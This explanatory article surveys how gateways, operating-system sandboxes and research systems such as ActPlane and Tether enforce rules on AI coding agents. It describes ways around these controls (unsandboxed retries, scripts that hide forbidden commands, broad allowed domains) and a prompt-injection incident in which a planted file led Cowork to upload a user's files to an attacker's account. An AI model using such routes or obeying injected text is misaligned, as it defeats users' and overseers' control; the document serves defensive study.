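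AgentCore can reject a new policy if its analysis finds a problem, such as a condition that is always true. But AWS offers an option to ignore these findings, which can let through a policy that permits far too much. The analysis is especially helpful when someone edits an existing policy. In one of AWS's examples, a discount policy excludes limited-edition products, and an edit adds a second condition that limits the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The edited policy looks stricter, but it permits a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old version refused.

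Other mistakes leave the gateway without a reliable identity or without any traffic to check. AWS's refund tutorial turns off caller authentication to keep the example simple, and warns readers to turn it on for real use. In Google's system, a policy can name an agent or tool server only if it is in Google's registry, which can add some agents automatically. An agent deployed without the right gateway settings has to be redeployed, because the settings can't be added later. If the agent contacts its model through an address that the administrator didn't include, the policy engine never receives the request. The engine also can't check replies that the model streams.

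A gateway can also fail open or closed. Google's example configuration sets `failOpen` to false, so calls stop if the policy engine is unavailable. Redpanda's gateway likewise refuses a call if it can't identify the agent or load the policy.

The gateway's own credential should allow only what its work requires. If the gateway only needs to issue refunds but uses an administrator's account for the payment system, a mistake in one policy could let an agent change customers' bank details. A credential limited to refunds would prevent that, whatever the policy permits.

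### The five rules at a gateway

Rule 4 (no refund of $500 or more without approval) suits a gateway best. One policy can permit smaller refunds, and another can permit larger ones after a matching approval. Both policies apply to every agent that uses the gateway, whatever its harness.

For rule 1 (never push to main), a gateway can refuse a push when the branch field is "main". The policy must also cover other operations that change the branch, such as merging. A push from the agent's shell doesn't pass through the gateway. If the shell's only credential for the code host is read-only and the gateway holds one with write access, the shell's push will fail and the agent will have to use the gateway's tool.

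Gateways can't easily enforce rule 2 (run the tests before committing), because edits, tests and commits usually happen on the agent's own machine. A company can instead apply a related rule when the work is shared, by allowing a merge only if the code host shows that the tests passed for that exact version. The agent can still commit untested code locally.

For rule 3 (data read from .env must not reach the network), a gateway can search the calls it receives for text that looks like a password or key. It can't inspect data that a program sends by another route. Moving credentials out of .env and into the gateway protects them better, because neither the agent nor its programs can then leak them. Programs that need a password directly, such as to open a test database, still have to read it from somewhere.

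Rule 5 (explain your reasoning before making changes) should stay in the prompt. A gateway can refuse calls that leave a "reason" field empty, but judging the reason would require a model, which would add a model call for each change and wrongly refuse some changes.

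## Operating-system limits on files, processes and the network

The operating system can refuse the system calls a script needs to open a file or contact a server, no matter what started the script. Hooks and gateways don't check these actions when the script takes them directly, because hooks check only the text of a command and gateways check only the requests that reach them.

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files, processes and network connections that a process and its children can reach. It therefore covers many routes that a hook misses, but it can't express a rule about refunds or branches.

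### What each mechanism decides on

Every process runs under a user account, and when it opens a file, the kernel checks that account against the file's permissions. This check does little to restrain a coding agent, which normally runs under the developer's account. Wiesen points out in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the agent can then do everything the developer can. Sandboxes add limits, usually by combining several mechanisms.

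| Mechanism | What it decides on | Typical use for an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User accounts | Which account is asking for a file | A separate account that can write only to the project |
| Mounts and namespaces (Linux) | Which files, processes and network connections exist for a command | A read-only disk, a writable project folder and no network |
| seccomp (Linux) | The type of system call and its numeric arguments | Blocking certain kinds of connection |
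| Landlock (Linux) | Kernel objects such as folders | Write access only inside the project |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | Operations listed in a profile | The same limits as on Linux |
| gVisor | System calls, most of which it handles itself | Code from many customers on one server |
| Virtual machine | Which disks, folders and network devices the guest system has | A separate computer for the agent |

A namespace is a private view of one part of the system. Bubblewrap, a small Linux program that both Claude Code and Codex use, starts a command in new namespaces. It can mount the disk read-only and the project folder writable, leave a folder out, or give the command a network with no outside connection.

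A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs at each system call. It can refuse a type of call or test numeric arguments, but it can't protect a particular file because it can't read file names, which are stored elsewhere in the process's memory. Landlock can limit access by folder. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock LSM*, Landlock's rules apply to kernel objects, and filtering system-call arguments is left to seccomp. A process can add to the Landlock restrictions it inherited but can't remove any. Salaün (2025), in *Landlock*, adds that a process needs no special privileges to restrict itself, so a harness can use Landlock without administrator rights. Codex keeps Landlock as a fallback where bubblewrap can't run, which Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, calls lighter but less comprehensive.

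These mechanisms and Seatbelt all rely on the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let a program escape. gVisor, which Digital Applied (2026) classes as a user-space kernel, reduces this risk by handling most system calls in an ordinary process. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. According to University of Cambridge guidance, programs have escaped from containers (groups of processes in namespaces) through kernel vulnerabilities. To escape from a virtual machine, a program would first have to break out of hardware-enforced virtualization.

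### A script that writes outside the project

Suppose a coding agent on Linux asks to run a project's build script. One line in the script adds text to `.bashrc`, a file in the developer's home directory that the shell runs whenever it starts. The tool call contains only the command to run the build script, so a hook that checks the call can't detect the change to `.bashrc`.

1. The harness passes the command to bubblewrap, which sets up the namespaces, makes the project folder writable and the rest of the disk read-only, and starts a shell.
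2. The shell starts the script as a child process. The child inherits the same limits and can't lift them.
3. The script asks the kernel to open `.bashrc` for writing.
4. The kernel finds that the file is on a read-only mount and returns an error code.
5. The script prints the error and stops. The harness sends the output to the model, including a line such as "Read-only file system".

The decision is deterministic and involves no model. It would be the same if the script had started another program to do the writing.

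When the operating system blocks an action, the agent receives only an error. A hook can return the rule and a permitted alternative, but the kernel's message doesn't show that a rule exists. A damaged disk can produce the same message, and a blocked connection can look like a failed name lookup. The agent may therefore try to repair something that isn't broken, or ask to run the command without the sandbox. To reduce this confusion, Claude Code adds the name of a blocked host to the command's output. For files, developers can list the writable folders in the instruction file.

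A permitted write can also cause harm later. If the agent changes a build step inside the project, the developer may then run it outside the sandbox with full access. OpenAI's *Permissions* advises treating writes to scripts and build steps as sensitive for this reason. Claude Code's sandbox blocks some of these writes even inside the project, such as those to git hooks and the settings of common code editors.

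The same list protects Claude Code's project settings and the folder that holds its hook scripts, so with the sandbox on, a script that the agent starts can't edit the hook that blocks pushes to main. Anthropic says the only way to lift this protection is to turn off file isolation completely.

### Why network rules usually need a proxy

A kernel can easily refuse all connections. Most developers want narrower rules, such as allowing access to a package registry and nothing else, and they write them with domain names. But the name is converted to a numeric address before a program opens a connection. A large service may use many addresses and change them often, and one address may serve many unrelated sites.

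The usual solution is for the operating system to block the command from every destination except a proxy, which checks the requested name against a list of allowed domains. In Claude Code on Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection, and a relay carries its traffic to the proxy. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections to anything but the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox because it needs the network access that the command lacks, and because a program that could reach the proxy's process might change or stop it.

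The first version of the Codex sandbox for Windows did not use firewall rules to block network access, because the developers wanted it to work without administrator rights. Instead, they set environment variables that directed network traffic to an address where nothing answered, and placed dummy versions of some network programs ahead of the real ones in the search path. Git and package installers then failed, as intended. But Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". A program can ignore the variables and open a connection itself, and some harmless programs do.

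The final version asks for administrator rights once, during setup. It creates a separate Windows account for offline commands and a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. The separate account was necessary because Windows can't tie a firewall rule to one restricted command. A rule against Python would also have blocked the developer's own Python programs.

A strict block also stops programs that don't support proxies. In Claude Code, most database drivers and plain `ssh` can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to an allowed host. Developers may then run these programs outside the sandbox, which also removes the limits on files.

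The domain name is also weak evidence of where data goes. Programs supply the name, and by default Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name an allowed host and reach a different one. An allowed name can also resolve to an address on the user's own machine. Claude Code and Codex both check for this, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's check as best-effort and recommends further network controls for anyone who expects such an attack.

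A company can replace Claude Code's proxy with one that decrypts and inspects traffic. Claude Code's domain lists then no longer apply to that traffic, so the new proxy has to enforce them. Claude Code uses two proxy ports for different protocols, and a command can connect through either. If the company replaces only one proxy, the company's rules don't cover traffic through the other.

### Three designs at Anthropic

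In May 2026, Anthropic explained why three of its products use different methods to contain the same family of models. The choice of method depended mainly on where the agent has to work and how well its users can judge what it does.

The chat product claude.ai can write and run code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The agent has no access to the user's computer, so Anthropic's main concern was to protect its own systems and keep customers isolated from each other. This also means the agent can't work on the user's own files in place.

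Claude Code has to work on the developer's machine, with their files and tools. At first it could read freely but needed approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic could rely on approvals because most users were developers who understand shell commands, but users developed approval fatigue within weeks. Anthropic then added a local sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can read files and write inside the project, but by default they cannot use the network. The operating system enforces these limits, so Claude Code can run most of these commands without asking.

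Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures convenience, and Anthropic does not report the number of harmful actions before and after. The argument for safety is that the sandbox limits the damage from commands that now run without a prompt, and that people may read the remaining prompts more carefully. Anthropic also says that auto mode does not replace a sandbox. Auto mode's classifier blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but lets some overeager actions through.

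Claude Cowork is an agent for general office work, and many of its users can't tell whether a shell command is dangerous. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that is always on and doesn't depend on their approval. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and contains only a settings folder and the folders the user has chosen. The user's credentials stay outside it.

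In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside process could grant an exception to the limits. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the limits apply, and injected text or a careless click may cause it to lift them. But if Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, users had no working agent to help them fix it, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and left code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can reach. That seems right for code, but with the loop outside, it is less clear that no outside process can grant an exception.

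A virtual machine also takes longer to start than a local sandbox, and it doesn't protect the folders the user shares with it. For those folders, Cowork offers three kinds of access: read-only, read and write, and a mode that lets the agent change files but not delete them. The software must follow any symbolic link before it checks a path, because a link inside a shared folder could otherwise lead to a file outside it.

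### When data left through an approved domain

A third party reported a flaw in Cowork that could be exploited without breaking the virtual machine. Cowork's proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. The attack began with a malicious file in the user's shared folder that contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy let the data through because the destination was on its list of allowed services.

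The proxy worked as designed. Its developers had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations, but besides answering the model's requests, the approved service accepted file uploads from anyone with an account. Anthropic concludes that allowing a domain grants access to every function a program can reach there. It also warns in its documentation that data can leave through permitted connections to broad domains such as github.com.

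Anthropic fixed the flaw with a second proxy that intercepts traffic to its service and accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so an upload with an attacker's key now fails. The proxy also blocks certain headers that could make the service fetch content from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, a program that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

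The fix resembles a gateway that replaces the agent's credential with its own. In both cases, the check must establish whose account a request uses as well as where it goes. A deployer can apply this to other services by asking whether an outsider could receive data at each allowed domain. If so, the deployer must either use a proxy that inspects the request or remove the domain from the list.

Anthropic's second lesson from the incident is that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor held up, while the proxy it had written itself failed. One company's experience is limited evidence, but established components have at least been attacked and repaired for years.

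### How Codex compares

Codex uses much the same mechanisms, but its defaults differ from Claude Code's in ways that affect the rules.

| | Claude Code | Codex on a developer's machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox by default | Off | On |
| Writable by default | The working folder and a temporary folder | The workspace and temporary folders |
| Network by default in the sandbox | New domains need a decision, usually from the user or a classifier | Off |
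| The project's `.git` folder | Writable, except git's hooks and configuration | Read-only |
| Platform can't enforce the limits | Runs commands without a sandbox | Refuses to run them |
| Windows without a Linux layer | No sandbox | Own sandbox |

The difference that matters most for rules 1 and 2 is how each tool treats the `.git` folder. A commit writes to that folder, so in Codex's default mode the agent needs approval to commit. Claude Code's sandbox allows ordinary commits.

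When a Codex task needs the network, a developer can switch on network access and add a proxy with domain rules. The proxy does nothing unless network access is also on, and commands have unrestricted access if the developer switches on the network alone. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, with a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

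The cloud version of Codex works in two phases. During setup, the container has network access and any secrets it needs to install software. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the developer allows network access. Few setups on a developer's machine separate the phases this cleanly.

Codex also lets developers collect file and network limits in a named profile. This one, adapted from OpenAI's examples, keeps commands from reading .env files:

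```toml
default_permissions = "no-env"

[permissions.no-env]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.no-env.filesystem]
glob_scan_max_depth = 5

[permissions.no-env.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

On Linux and Windows, Codex searches for matching files before the sandbox starts, and the depth setting limits how far down it searches, so a .env file in a deeper folder may stay readable. Codex also normally ignores the whole profile and uses the older settings if any configuration file it loads contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting.

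OpenAI's developers considered three existing Windows features before building their own sandbox. The first suited only programs whose needs are known in advance. The second, which some editions of Windows lack, provides a separate temporary desktop where the agent couldn't work directly on the developer's project. The third would have made the project writable for every low-trust program on the computer. Their own sandbox has a special identity, and Windows allows a write only if both the account and that identity have permission. This let the developers make a project folder writable for the sandbox without making it writable for other low-trust programs.

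### What the sandbox doesn't decide

The operating system has no information about what the user wanted. Narrower limits reduce the damage from an unwanted action, but if the project folder is writable, the agent can delete everything in it.

The operating system also can't interpret a request sent to another computer, such as one for a refund. Even a proxy that decrypts the traffic would need definitions of the service's operations and fields, which would make it a kind of gateway.

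A more common problem is that part of the agent runs outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead, so a sandbox setting that blocks reading a file doesn't stop the Read tool, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages. Hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Similarly, Codex's permission profiles don't govern MCP servers or connectors to other apps.

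Permission rules can close part of this gap. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code builds the sandbox from the paths in both the permission rules and the sandbox settings. With the sandbox on, a deny rule for reading .env covers both the Read tool and every program that a shell command starts, including the Python scripts that the rule alone misses.

Cowork's local tool servers also run outside its virtual machine. Anthropic moved them there because they were hard to audit inside, broke when the virtual machine changed, and sometimes needed programs on the host, such as a database. It treats them as software the user chose to install and lets administrators decide which to permit. An agent whose code can't leave the virtual machine could still affect the host through one of these servers, so each server needs its own limits.

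Developers can put one boundary around everything by running the whole harness in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says isolation matters most when the agent runs unattended or with fewer prompts. The harness must still reach its model, so this environment needs at least one open network route.

### Mistakes that weaken the limits

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox is off until somebody enables it, so it is a mistake to assume that it is on. Digital Applied's guide, however, says Claude Code ships it by default. The sandbox may also fail to start. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, for example, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. Claude Code then runs commands without a sandbox unless it is configured to exit.

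A company can set stricter behaviour in managed settings:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/.aws", "~/.ssh"]
    }
  }
}
```

The second setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start. It will therefore exit on any Windows computer without WSL2, the Linux layer for Windows, which a company that uses several operating systems has to plan for. Inside containers, bubblewrap may have to run in a weaker mode, which Anthropic recommends only if the container itself provides enough isolation.

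The third setting closes an exception that lets Claude ask to repeat a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. In Manual mode, Claude Code normally asks the user for approval, but if an allow rule covers the command, it repeats the command outside the sandbox without a prompt. A developer may have written that rule assuming the sandbox would contain the command. In bypassPermissions mode, the retry also needs no approval, and sandboxed commands can reach any domain that the settings don't explicitly deny, unless the allowed list is locked.

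Developers can also permanently exclude commands from the sandbox, since some tools, such as Docker, don't work inside it. The sandbox doesn't limit an excluded command's access to files or the network. This is more dangerous if the command runs a file that the agent can edit, because the agent could write new instructions into that file from inside the sandbox and have them run outside it. If a tool needs only one more folder or domain, it is safer to add that to the sandbox's settings.

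Settings from several files can combine into a wider policy than anyone intended. The company's value overrides the developer's for an on-or-off setting, but Claude Code merges lists, so a developer can add entries to the company's list. Companies can lock the lists of readable paths and allowed domains, but they can't stop a developer's personal settings from adding excluded commands or writable paths. Repository settings are more worrying, because the developer may never have read them. If the company disables the unsandboxed retry, as in the example above, Claude Code also ignores repository settings that would loosen the sandbox.

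A broad write permission can undo the limits. If commands can write to a folder that holds programs, or to a shell's startup files, something outside the sandbox may later run what they wrote. Access to Docker's local socket is worse because any program that can send Docker requests can use it to act on the whole host. Anthropic advises developers who loosen either the file or the network limits to check that they haven't undone the other. A command with unrestricted file access might change the system to gain network access, and a command with open network access can send out any file it can read.

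By default, Claude Code's sandbox leaves almost the whole computer readable, including cloud access keys and SSH keys. Commands also inherit environment variables, where many developers keep passwords. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block, so the deployer has to name each one. The `denyRead` entries in the example cover two common credential folders, but they also stop git from using the SSH keys in one of them, so some legitimate work will fail until the developer provides another way to log in.

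Isolation can also hide the agent from a company's security team. Many companies install software that watches each computer for suspicious programs, but it treats Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect what runs inside. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, though Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company with strict monitoring rules should settle how it will monitor such an agent before deploying it.

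Developers can easily test these limits incorrectly by running a command outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a command that the user types at the shell prompt usually runs outside it, so its success doesn't show what the agent can do. Anthropic recommends asking Claude to run the test command and declining any offer to retry it. Codex has a separate command that runs a program in its sandbox, so developers can test a policy without a model.

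### The five rules at the operating system

For rule 1 (never push to main), the sandbox can block all access to the code host, including pushes from inside a script. It can't block pushes to main while allowing pushes to other branches, because both go to the same server over an encrypted connection. To allow some pushes, the deployer can leave only a read-only credential in the sandbox and send pushes through the gateway, as described earlier. On a Mac, Claude Code's sandbox doesn't support git over SSH. Anthropic suggests switching to HTTPS or, for those who have to keep SSH, running git's network commands outside the sandbox. The second option exempts git push, the command that rule 1 restricts, from the sandbox's limits.

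The sandboxes described here can't enforce rule 2 (run the tests before committing) because they keep no record of whether the tests passed. Codex makes the `.git` folder read-only, so the agent has to ask before it commits, and the person who answers can check the test results. Some research systems, covered in the next section, add such records to the operating system's checks.

A sandbox helps most with Rule 3 (data read from .env must not reach the network). If nothing in the task needs the passwords in .env, the deployer can block all programs from reading the file. If the program under test needs them, the deployer can leave the file readable and cut off network access. The program then can't send the passwords itself, but it may print them in an error message. The harness would pass that message to a model on a remote server, and the agent could repeat the passwords through a tool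 outside the sandbox.

Claude Code offers another solution on Linux, called masking. Programs in the sandbox read a placeholder instead of the real key. When a program sends a request to an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key, so the request works without the program or the model ever holding the real value. This requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, which is an experimental feature. Masking also doesn't suit a password that a program needs for a direct database connection, which bypasses the proxy. To mask only part of a file, the developer supplies a pattern that finds the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, programs can read the real file by default, so a stricter setting is better for .env.

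For rule 4 (no refund of $500 or more without approval), the sandbox can block every direct connection to the payment system and leave only the gateway reachable. The gateway's refund policy then applies to calls from the agent's scripts as well as its tools, provided the tools also run inside the sandbox.

Restricting files or connections with a sandbox would not help enforce Rule 5 (explain your reasoning before making changes), so the rule stays in the prompt.

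## Operating-system checks that follow actions, tested on indirect execution

An ordinary sandbox can't enforce a rule about the order of actions, because it keeps no record of earlier ones. *ContractWarden* (2026) gives the example of a rule that cuts off network access after a program reads a certain file, and that still applies when the data passes through other files. Mechanisms such as seccomp and Landlock don't express such a rule by themselves.

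To enforce such rules on scripts as well as tool calls, a check has to observe and record operating-system events. ActPlane, a research system for Linux, does this with fixed rules. Its developers also compared it with checks on tool calls in one of the few experiments that include indirect execution.

### Rule 2 as an ActPlane policy

ActPlane's engine runs inside the Linux kernel. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets the kernel run small, pre-checked programs at fixed points, such as when a process starts or opens a file. Deployers write policies in a short rule language. For a Python project, rule 2 (run the tests before committing) could look like this, adapted from one of the developers' examples:

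```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule tested-commits:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT
  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0 since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run pytest, fix any failures, then commit again."
```

The first line attaches the label AGENT to the agent's process. The rule stops any `git commit` from a process with this label, unless the test program pytest has finished successfully (exit code 0) since the last change to a Python file. Suppose the agent edits a file and then runs a release script that commits the change.

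1. The edit matches the pattern for Python files, so the engine treats any earlier test run as out of date.
2. The harness starts the script. The tool call doesn't mention a commit, so a hook that looks for one lets it through.
3. The script starts git. The new process has inherited the label AGENT from the script, and the engine has no record of a test run since the edit, so it kills git.
4. ActPlane looks up the text after `because`, and a hook in the harness passes it to the model.
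5. The agent runs pytest. If a test fails, the exit code isn't 0 and commits remain forbidden. Once the tests pass, the agent can run the script again and the commit succeeds.

The decision is deterministic and doesn't depend on how the agent started git. But this policy accepts any successful run of pytest, even one that covers a single file, and it ignores changes to non-Python files. If the agent runs the same tests through a different program, they may not count. The engine also detects a commit only when git starts, so it would miss a program that changes the project's history without starting git.

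Rule 1 (never push to main) is harder to express. A rule that matches a program's launch can test only one word of the program's arguments, so a deployer can forbid every `git push` by the agent but can't write a pattern that requires both "push" and "main".

### Labels and stricter child policies

ActPlane enforces rule 3 (data read from .env must not reach the network) with the data labels described earlier. A process's labels also pass to any process it starts.

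Labels accumulate during a session, so the engine may eventually refuse harmless work because a program still carries an old label. ActPlane's developers suggest starting a fresh subprocess, which they say clears inherited labels. This is risky for rule 3, which relies on child processes keeping the label. Deployers should make sure the agent can't clear labels this way itself.

Policies form a hierarchy. Each group of processes belongs to a domain *D*, whose policy consists of everything in the parent domain's policy plus local additions:

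policy(*D*) = policy(parent(*D*)) + local(*D*)

For example, a company's policy might require tests before every commit. An agent that delegates documentation work to a subagent can add a rule that the subagent may write only in the docs folder, but it can't drop the requirement for tests. A checker in the kernel rejects any addition that would change an inherited rule. It also rejects new labels that would satisfy an inherited rule's exception, since an agent could otherwise use them to exempt itself from the rule.

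The hierarchy protects rules already in the parent's policy. If the agent writes the first version of that policy and leaves a rule out, the hierarchy can't protect that rule.

### Refusing an action or killing the process

An ActPlane rule has one of three effects. `notify` lets the operation happen and informs the agent. `block` refuses the operation before the kernel performs it, and the program receives an error and continues. `kill` ends the process after the operation.

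Whether `kill` acts in time depends on the operation. In the policy for rule 2, the forbidden operation is starting git, so `kill` should end git before it records the commit. But if a rule forbids deleting a file, `kill` ends the program after the file is gone. ActPlane's developers recommend `block` for an agent that has made a mistake and can try something else, and `kill` for a compromised agent that might look for another way around the rule.

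Joos and Pradel measured the effects of late reactions in another system, AgentSentinel, which has a language model review events after they happen and kills the process if the model flags a problem. Of 340 attacks, 24 took full effect before the system killed the process, and 37 took partial effect, such as a truncated upload that reached the attacker. ActPlane's engine should react sooner because it decides in the kernel without calling a model, but it could still be too late, since a single system call can delete a file.

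Not every Linux computer supports `block`. According to ActPlane's code documentation, refusing an operation before it happens requires BPF to be in the kernel's list of active security modules. A deployer who relies on `block` should therefore try a forbidden operation on each type of machine to confirm that it is refused. Loading the engine also requires administrator rights, according to ActPlane's README, although the agent itself then runs under the user's own account. Some companies don't give developers administrator rights.

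A Codex agent translated all 607 policies in ActPlane's survey that concern events. Of the resulting clauses, 66% only notify, 29% block and 5% kill. The translation cost less than three cents per policy, and every policy compiled on the first or second attempt. A rule that compiles is well formed, but it may not match the right events.

### The test on direct and indirect violations

For their main experiment, the developers took 38 of these policies from 15 projects. Twenty concern a single event and 18 an event together with earlier ones. For each policy, a Codex agent wrote five traces, which are realistic stretches of coding work in the project. Two of the five comply with the rule but come close to breaking it or look as if they do. The other three break it in different ways:

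- In a direct violation, the tool call itself contains the forbidden operation.
- In a script violation, the agent writes the operation into a script and runs the script in a separate step.
- In a hidden violation, the operation is in a supporting file that runs when the agent starts something harmless-looking.

This gives 190 traces, 38 of each kind, of which 76 comply and 114 don't. The researchers replayed each trace under five checks and let the agent continue for up to five more tool steps. A language model then judged the outcome. A violation counted as handled correctly if the check intervened, the agent learned of the violation, and the agent tried to comply. A compliant trace counted as correct if the check didn't interfere.

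| Check | Violations handled (of 114) | Compliant traces left alone (of 76) | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model that allows or blocks each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks labels on data between tool calls | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane's engine without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane with explanations | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

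A check that never intervened would have scored 40%, because 76 of the 190 traces comply. The three tool-call checks scored only slightly higher. They missed most violations and disrupted about a third of the legitimate work. A check that refused everything and always got the agent to comply would have scored 60%, and only the full version of ActPlane exceeded that.

The three tool-call checks detected 34% to 40% of violations, and full ActPlane detected 77.2%. The gap came mainly from violations hidden by indirect execution, almost none of which the tool-call checks caught. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations. Rules that depend on earlier events widened the gap because the tool-call checks kept no lasting record of the order of actions.

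Checks on tool calls can avoid that second weakness, since the pair of hooks described earlier for rule 2 keeps such a record. The experiment didn't include these hooks, so it doesn't show how well a carefully built harness check would enforce rule 2 against direct violations. It also didn't test a gateway or branch protection at the code host.

### How far to trust the benchmark

ActPlane's developers also designed the test, and they made two thirds of the violations indirect. That is a sensible way to test whether a check covers scripts, but the 75.8% doesn't estimate how often ActPlane would be right in ordinary work, where the share of indirect violations is unknown. If most violations are direct, the advantage over a hook will be smaller.

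GPT-5.5 wrote the traces, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rules for every system except the model filter, and Qwen3.6-27B served as the tested agent, the model filter and the judge. The researchers reviewed 50 randomly chosen judgments and every case the judge flagged, and agreed with all of them. They also repeated the experiment with DeepSeek V4 Pro in place of Qwen, and ActPlane again came first, with 77.4%. This makes it less likely that the ranking depends on one model, but both rounds used the same traces.

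The quality of the translated rules limited the result. Of ActPlane's 18 wrongful interventions, 17 came from rules that were too broad. Other rules were too narrow and missed violations. When the researchers showed the translating model the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to handle and let it revise the rules once, detection rose from 77.2% to 94.7%. However, they reran only those 28 traces. The new rules may interrupt more legitimate work or do less well on violations the model hasn't seen.

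A deployer can use the same method by collecting real violations and correcting the rules. Also rerunning the compliant examples after each change would be wise.

### What an explanation is worth

The version of ActPlane without explanations used the same engine but gave the agent only a generic denial. It detected 75.4% of violations, nearly as many as the full version. But the agent then complied in only 31.4% of the detected cases (27 of 86), compared with 97.7% (86 of 88) when it received the reason. A generic denial, like an ordinary sandbox's error message, doesn't tell the agent how it can still finish the task.

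The difference probably exaggerates how much explanations improve enforcement. The judge counted a violation as handled only if the agent became aware of it, so the scoring favours explanations. If the engine stopped a forbidden commit but the agent never understood why, the trace could count as a failure even though the rule held. The experiment therefore measures how well agents recover after a detection, without a separate count of the forbidden effects each version prevented.

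Explanations also increased the number of compliant traces the engine disturbed, from one to 18 of 76. The judge counted any visible warning about a compliant action as an error. Much of the increase may come from overly broad `notify` rules, which have no noticeable effect if the agent never receives the message. A team that adds explanations should expect its badly written rules to become more disruptive.

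ActPlane needs the harness to deliver the explanation. The kernel reports only the number of the matching rule, a program outside the kernel turns it into text, and a hook passes the text to the agent. If that hook breaks, the kernel can still refuse the action, but the agent has to guess why. An explanation may also help an agent that is following an attacker's instructions evade the check, since it describes what the check detects. For such an agent, the explanation should name the permitted alternative without listing everything the rule covers.

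### Overhead and tests on other tasks

In its developers' tests, ActPlane with 32 rules loaded made a replay of 68 agent actions take 1.9% longer and a build of the Linux kernel take 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. The build slows down more because it constantly starts processes and opens files, while an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model.

No rule matched in these tests, so they leave out the time an agent spends after a refusal, reading the explanation and making further model calls. One such call takes 2 to 10 seconds, far longer than all the kernel checks for a tool call. A rule that wrongly stops the agent a few times will add more delay than the engine does.

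The researchers tested ActPlane on 21 coding tasks from OctoBench, choosing tasks with at least one requirement that ActPlane could check. Scores rose by 9.9 points for doing what the user had asked and 9.7 for implementation and testing, but only 2.8 for compliance. A second agent wrote the rules and revised them 110 times during the runs, so some of the improvement may come from that agent's guidance rather than from enforcement.

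ActPlane did better on OpenAgentSafety, a safety test with 361 tasks that tell an agent to do something harmful, such as sending out credentials or deleting system settings. The agent caused an unsafe outcome in 106 tasks without ActPlane and in 28 of those tasks with it, a reduction of 74%. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

The test conditions were favourable because a model wrote a separate policy for each task after reading the task description, which often named the files or commands involved in the harm. A policy written from the user's request can't anticipate a prompt injection in the same way, because the injection arrives later, in a tool's output.

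ActPlane's kernel engine doesn't cover the harms in the 28 remaining failures. In some, the harm was in a message or in the content of a file. In others, the agent changed a database or uploaded a file inside a separate service, where the engine didn't observe the operation. The engine would miss violations of Rule 4 (no refund of $500 or more without approval) for the same reason.

### Trying a command on a disposable copy

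ActPlane has to apply its rules while a program is running. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google DeepMind that lets a command finish before its effects become permanent. Tether runs each command in a copy-on-write sandbox, where the program can read the real files but any changes go to a temporary layer. It records the system calls and identifies which files the command read, copied or changed. If the policy allows all of these operations, Tether applies the changes to the real files; otherwise it discards them.

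A network request can't be undone in this way. Tether therefore sends outgoing traffic through a proxy, which holds each request until Tether has checked everything the command has done so far against the policy.

The policy uses ordered labels, for example Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. Tether keeps a label σ(*r*) for each file *r*, and a label *T* for the most sensitive data that has entered the agent's context. In simplified form, its main rules are:

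- If the agent reads *r*, then *T* becomes max(*T*, σ(*r*)).
- If the agent writes to *r*, then σ(*r*) becomes max(σ(*r*), *T*).
- If a command copies *s* to *d*, then σ(*d*) becomes σ(*s*), or the label of the folder if that is stricter.
- A command may upload *s* only if max(*T*, σ(*s*)) is Public or the destination is on an approved list.

Suppose .env is Secret and the agent regularly uploads a public build report. If a script copies .env into the report, the report becomes Secret, and Tether refuses the next upload even though the command is the same. The copy didn't put the secret into the agent's context, so *T* is unchanged and the agent can still upload other public files. This is less restrictive than cutting off the network after any contact with .env.

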